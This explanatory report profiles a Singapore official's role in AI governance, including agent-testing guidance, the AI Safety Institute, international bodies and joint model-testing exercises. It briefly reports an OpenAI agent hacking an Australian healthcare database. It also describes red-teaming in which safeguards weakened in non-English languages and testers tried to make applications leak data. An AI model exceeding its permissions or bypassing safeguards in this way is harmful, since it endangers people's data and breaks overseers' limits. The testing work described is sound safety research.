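The starter kit for testing agents that Ng announced in October 2026 also applies the lesson about intermediate steps. Testers check whether an agent reached the right outcome, which tools it used, what information it opened, and whether it stayed within its permissions. Ng also named the first five companies accredited as AI testers under a Foundation programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Chee explains that a company must pass checks on its technical competence, track record and finances to qualify.

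The first four of those companies also contributed feedback or experience to the agentic framework. This overlap is unsurprising in a small market, and testers know things about AI failures that officials do not. But these companies stand to gain if Singapore's approach creates demand for testing, which is another reason to involve outsiders in the drafting.

### The AI Safety Institute

Wong is Co-Director of the Singapore AI Safety Institute, which does research and testing and is not a regulator. The Government designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, as the institute in 2024.

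Broadly, the Digital Trust Centre provides the scientific base, and Wong connects its work to government policy and to institutes abroad, though their roles overlap. According to her event profile, she oversees the institute's priority work on policy, engineering and research while "working closely with" the centre. The profile does not state who decides what to study or how the co-directors settle disagreements, so the institute's scientific results should not be credited to her personally. The institute is also linked to IMDA through the October starter kit, on which IMDA and the Foundation consulted the institute and more than 20 companies.

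### Her views on AI risk

Wong mostly discusses AI risk as a problem of using the technology well. In 2024 she told Roy Choudhury that agentic systems could transform the workplace and that "we have to understand how to deploy them widely, and responsibly". She said AI in government "isn't about replacing human judgment but augmenting it".

In August 2026 she told DPEX Network that agents would save people time and make services more accessible, and that she was "very excited by the technology". She was also concerned about "how we bound the risks and understand them" and how to explain them to users. On liability, she said the working group had "raised a lot of questions", including some about data protection that still needed answers.

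Wong expects agents to spread and wants companies to control them. She does not discuss in either interview whether some systems should be kept off the market altogether. Teo was blunter, saying in July that the errors, risks and safety issues of agents "are honestly not completely well understood" (Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*).

### Is voluntary guidance enough?

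The Government argues for guidance partly on the grounds that existing laws already apply to AI. When Andre Low asked in Parliament for a plan to regulate agents, MDDI (2025) pointed to the PDPA, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act. An employer that uses AI to choose staff will have to meet the same fairness rules as one that does not. MDDI (2026) also cited timing in February when asked about compulsory content filters and watermarks, replying that testing standards and technical solutions were still developing. A rule written too early could lock a bad method into law, whereas guidance can be revised quickly, as IMDA showed by updating its agentic framework within four months.

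Guidance can also lead to law. In July, MDDI (2026) said sector guidelines give regulators feedback as they consider future policies. It cited election advertising as an area where existing rules had fallen short and Parliament had acted.

Critics have focused on what happens if companies do not follow the guidance. In May 2026 the opposition MP Sylvia Lim asked what would trigger a move from a voluntary code to enforceable standards in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) answered that organisations "should not allow high stakes or irreversible actions" without human review, and that it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents. It named no trigger and no consequence for a company that skips the review. In July Alex Yeo asked which thresholds would justify regulation, and whether the ministry would require human oversight of automated decisions that seriously affect people. The ministry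 listed general factors, such as the type of harm and whether existing measures work, but gave no threshold and made no commitment on oversight. When another member raised tighter requirements, MDDI referred to this answer.

The liability paper complicates the Government's argument. Existing law deters careless companies only if regulators or victims can enforce it, and Wong's working group found that people harmed by an agent might struggle to prove who was at fault. The problem is smaller where a regulator can investigate, as the PDPC can after a data breach. It is greatest for someone like Z, who has no contract with the company behind the agent and may have to reconstruct what happened inside another company's system. The framework could help if judges came to treat it as a measure of reasonable care, but that would require a court case brought after someone had suffered a loss.

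Events in late 2026 put more pressure on the voluntary approach. In September, Teo raised the idea of AI safety regulation, according to AsiaOne's *Josephine Teo moots AI safety regulation* (2026). An OpenAI agent then turned out to have hacked an Australian national healthcare database. On 6 October, Teo said the Government was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses as systems become more autonomous, according to CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026). No Singapore agency had reported an attack by an unsupervised AI agent.

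The next day Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, told Parliament that existing guidelines and regulations applied to agents and that the Government was reviewing how to strengthen them. He also said that regulators were already working with operators of critical infrastructure on safeguards, whether voluntary or not (Tan, 2026, *Existing guidelines apply to agentic AI risks; government reviewing safeguards*). Binding rules may therefore come first in particular sectors, through regulators other than IMDA.

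On 4 November another senior minister of state, Jasmin Lau, told Parliament that Singapore was working with industry, regulators and international partners to develop safeguards and standards for AI agents, according to AsiaOne's *Who answers for AI agents?* (2026). Lim's question about what would make them compulsory remained unresolved.

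## International advisory and chairing roles

Wong sits on several international bodies that advise governments on AI and data protection but cannot make law. She holds most of these seats through her job, either as Singapore's nominee or on behalf of IMDA or the PDPC. Only her seat on a professional association's advisory board looks like a personal appointment.

### The OECD group on AI and privacy

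The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a group of mostly wealthy democracies that agrees on policy standards. Singapore is not a member but takes part in its AI work. In February 2024, Wong co-wrote the post announcing a new OECD Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy. The group was meant to bring together AI and privacy specialists, who had worked separately at the OECD for years, according to the OECD's *AI, Data & Privacy*.

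Wong co-chaired it with Reuven Eidelman of Israel's Privacy Protection Authority and Clara Neppel of the IEEE, an engineers' association. She told IAPP in March 2024 that regulators should "unpack" existing laws to find their limits and make sure that, within those limits, "people can use the data they need in order to innovate".

The main output from her time as co-chair is the OECD's *AI, Data Governance and Privacy*, which its Digital Policy Committee approved on 20 June 2024. It compares each of the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI with the organisation's privacy guidelines, which date from 1980. Some of the differences are differences in vocabulary. AI specialists usually use "fairness" to mean that a system does not treat groups such as men and women differently without good reason, while privacy lawyers mainly use it to mean handling people's data openly and in ways they would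 expect. A hiring model with equal error rates for men and women could be fair in the first sense but unfair in the second if the company trained it on data that applicants had supplied for another purpose.

Other differences are real conflicts. Suppose a bank uses a model to reject a loan application and the applicant asks why. The bank could show her the past cases that most influenced the decision, but those are other customers' records. Even with the names removed, they might help someone work out whose data the bank used to train the model. The OECD cites research showing that some methods of explaining a model make such attacks easier. Privacy law gives the applicant a claim to an explanation and the other customers a claim to confidentiality. The bank could tell her how much weight the model gave to each piece of her own data, as Spain's regulator suggests. That exposes less about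 other people, but it may not help her much if the model is complicated.

The OECD does not settle how much explanation is enough. It recommends more work on privacy-enhancing technologies and more cooperation between the two communities.

OECD staff led the drafting with Winston Maxwell, a law academic in Paris, and the expert group contributed ideas. Wong's role as co-chair therefore does not make her an author of the findings. The report uses the PDPC's March 2024 guidelines as an example of what companies should tell users, but also draws on guidance from France, Spain, the UK and others. It lists Wong under IMDA, which suggests she served in an official capacity, but does not explain who chose the co-chairs.

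### The International AI Safety Report

Wong is Singapore's nominee on the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, which summarises the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and the risks it poses. The UK commissioned the report after hosting the first AI Safety Summit in November 2023, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. Thirty governments, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD each nominated a representative to the panel.

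Wong's name appears in the interim edition, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), and in the first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025). She was still Singapore's representative in July 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice on the panel. The second full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, lists Singapore among the nominating countries but does not name the individual members. Some countries had changed their representatives by then. For example, Bronwyn Fox represented Australia in the 2025 edition, but the Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* page names Liming Zhu. Wong's membership is therefore certain only up to July 2025.

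Panel members advise Bengio on the content and promote the findings in their own countries. For the 2026 edition they gave only technical feedback, and neither they nor the report endorsed any policy. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), the experts who wrote it had "full discretion" over its content. Many of the other nominees were scientists, including Canada's chief science adviser and Sony's chief technology officer. As a lawyer and policy official, Wong was probably better placed to apply the findings in Singapore than to correct the science.

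### Which GPAI job does she hold?

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) promotes responsible AI, and Singapore was a founding member in 2020. GPAI merged with the OECD's AI work in July 2024 and now has 46 member countries plus the European Union, according to OECD's *About the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)*. It has three governing bodies:

- **The Council**, where ministers set the overall direction.
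- **The Plenary**, which meets at least twice a year, approves the work programme and publications, and decides on new members.
- **The Steering Group**, which prepares proposals for the Plenary and has no power to decide anything.

Wong's event profile lists her as "Co-Chair" of GPAI without specifying a level. Under the rules in GPAI (2024), the chairs are countries. The Plenary picks them each year, and the same country or pair of countries chairs all three bodies. Digital Today reports that Singapore and South Korea are the co-chairs for 2026.

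Two ministers, Singapore's Josephine Teo and South Korea's science minister Bae Kyunghoon, co-chaired the Council meeting in New Delhi on 20 February, according to OECD's *GPAI Council Meeting in New Delhi, India* (2026). Wong therefore most likely represents Singapore as co-chair of the Plenary and the Steering Group. An official using the title has a precedent, as Digital Watch's *Open Forum #38 Harnessing AI innovation while respecting privacy rights* describes Juraj Čorba, an expert at a Slovak ministry, as Chair of GPAI.

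A co-chair at that level can influence what members discuss and which proposals reach them. But the Plenary decides by consensus, so one member can block a proposal that Singapore supports. The profile also credits Wong with leading GPAI "in implementing" safe and trustworthy AI, which overstates the job because GPAI produces analysis and tools, and governments decide whether to use them.

The plans ministers discussed in February include more analysis of AI agents, a call for open-source tools for trustworthy AI, and a policy toolkit for countries outside GPAI. These plans suit Singapore well because it has its own agentic framework and open-source testing software to offer. But many members are interested in these subjects, so the fit is not evidence that Wong or Singapore put them on the agenda.

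### A personal seat at the IAPP

Wong's term on the advisory board of the AI Governance Center at the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) runs from 2023 to 2026. The board advises the centre on how AI governance is developing as a profession. IAPP's *AI Governance Center Advisory Board* page lists her by her official titles but invites applications through an annual call for volunteers, so she probably serves in a personal capacity. Other members include academics, consultants, and lawyers from OpenAI, Adobe and Cohere.

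Wong also holds the association's AI governance certificate. She advises the association while her own agency, IMDA, promotes its courses. Nothing suggests that her seat led to IMDA's July 2026 training agreement with the association, but it would be useful to know whether she took part in the negotiations.

### Data protection networks and ASEAN's contract clauses

When the PDPC announced Wong's promotion, it described her as "key" to its joining the Global Privacy Assembly, a worldwide network of data protection authorities, and to its chairing of the Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum, a regional one. The PDPC holds both the membership and the chair. The two networks help regulators compare cases and agree on common positions, but they cannot overrule a member.

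Members of the Assembly keep much of their freedom to set their own policies, as the example of web scraping shows. In August 2023 a group of authorities from the Assembly warned that scraping raises significant privacy concerns. That October the Assembly itself noted that the mass collection of training data was hard to reconcile with the principle of collecting only what is necessary. The PDPC's 2026 guidelines still let developers use publicly available personal data without consent.

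The PDPC also says its international work has led to closer cooperation on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) Model Contractual Clauses, which are ready-made terms for companies that send personal data across borders. For example, a Singapore retailer that uses a call centre in the Philippines can include them in its contract to require the call centre to protect customers' records. The clauses are voluntary but bind companies once they sign, so they have more practical legal effect than anything else in this part of her work.

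ASEAN's ministers approved the clauses in January 2021, before Wong joined IMDA. For her time there, the PDPC claims only that ASEAN strengthened its partnerships with the European Commission and a network of Ibero-American regulators on using the clauses. This should help companies that trade between these regions, although using the clauses does not exempt them from European data protection law.

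### The ASEAN guide to AI

Singapore also led the work on the ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics, which the region's digital ministers launched in Singapore on 2 February 2024. The guide covers how companies and governments can design and use traditional AI responsibly. A supplement on generative AI followed in January 2025. According to IMDA's *ASEAN Working Group on AI Governance (WG-AI)*, IMDA chairs the group that wrote the supplement and now coordinates AI projects across ASEAN. AI governance policy is part of Wong's job, but IMDA does not name her as the group's chair or as an author of either document.

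Because the guide is voluntary, countries with very different laws and resources can accept it more easily, but a company operating in several of them still has to check each country's law. The working group's partners include Microsoft and Google, and it has run events with both. Their expertise is useful, but they have an interest in how strict the region's rules become.

### Testing models with other institutes

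Wong co-directs the Singapore AI Safety Institute (AISI), which works with its counterparts abroad through an international network. Singapore co-leads the network's testing work.

Before the International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run to learn how different countries could test the same model, according to the network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

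Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) describes the second exercise, in which Singapore, Japan and the UK examined whether test results change with the language. A model that refuses to help with a crime in English might help in another language. The testers used Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, and covered five categories of harm, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*. They translated the test questions, ran them on the models, and had both a language model and human reviewers grade the answers. The models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader's reliability varied too, so an institute that relied on it alone could misjudge how safe a model was.

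The third exercise was on AI agents, and its main aim was to work out how to test them. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led those for cybersecurity. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* does not list the United States, which had co-led the trial run, as a participant.

Singapore has since worked with South Korea to study whether AI agents can do routine office tasks without leaking data. It also ran a 2026 challenge in which participants from 14 countries used English and regional languages to try to make generative AI applications leak data. Singapore AISI reports that the applications' security was inconsistent and that their protections across languages were inadequate.

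These exercises are the most technical part of Singapore's international work on AI. The institutes publish the results jointly, so Wong's contribution is best understood as helping maintain the partnerships that produce them.

### The Singapore Consensus

In April 2025 Singapore hosted a conference where more than 100 experts from 11 countries tried to agree on which AI safety research is most urgent. The conference produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). IMDA officials describe its three areas in the OECD's *Strengthening global AI Safety*. Risk assessment means measuring how likely and how serious a harm is. Development means specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it meets the specification. Control means monitoring a system in use and being able to intervene.

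Wong was one of the participants, and the conference website calls her a "Contributor", but neither label shows that she wrote any of the text. IMDA had a larger part in the 2026 edition. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026) lists IMDA's Lee Wan Sie as a member of the steering committee and several IMDA colleagues as helping to coordinate the writing or run the secretariat. According to Singapore AISI, the new edition covers AI agents in more depth and has a companion report on managing their risks.

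The Consensus is a research agenda and does not commit any company to fund the work or any government to act on the results. Its value lies partly in who agreed to it. The 2026 steering committee included Bengio, who works in Canada, Stuart Russell, who works in the United States, and researchers from Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Lab. Few governments could host such a group without appearing to side with either the United States or China.

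### What a small state gains

Singapore cannot force larger countries to adopt its approach, so it has more to gain than they do from forums that work by agreement. In GPAI it has the same formal standing as the United States, although it is not an OECD member. Its officials also learn early what other governments are planning, and can promote rules that its companies could easily follow.

Voluntary standards sometimes become law. The OECD's definition of an AI system is now part of the EU's AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty. A country that helps draft such a definition can influence laws it has no vote on. But that definition came from a formal recommendation that governments had adopted. Most of Wong's documented roles involve expert group reports or research agendas, which are much further from legislation.

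IMDA officials also argue that Singapore presents Southeast Asian views to global bodies and brings global ideas back to the region. Singapore's role as chair of the ASEAN group gives this claim some support, but other countries also represent the region. Indonesia, for instance, had its own member on the AI safety panel.

GPAI and the testing network have no binding force. This does little harm when Singapore wants to keep its own rules flexible, but it matters more when Singapore needs someone else to act. Its institute can show that an application's protections are weaker in Malay than in English, but neither body can order a developer abroad to fix them if the developer decides the fix is not worth the money.
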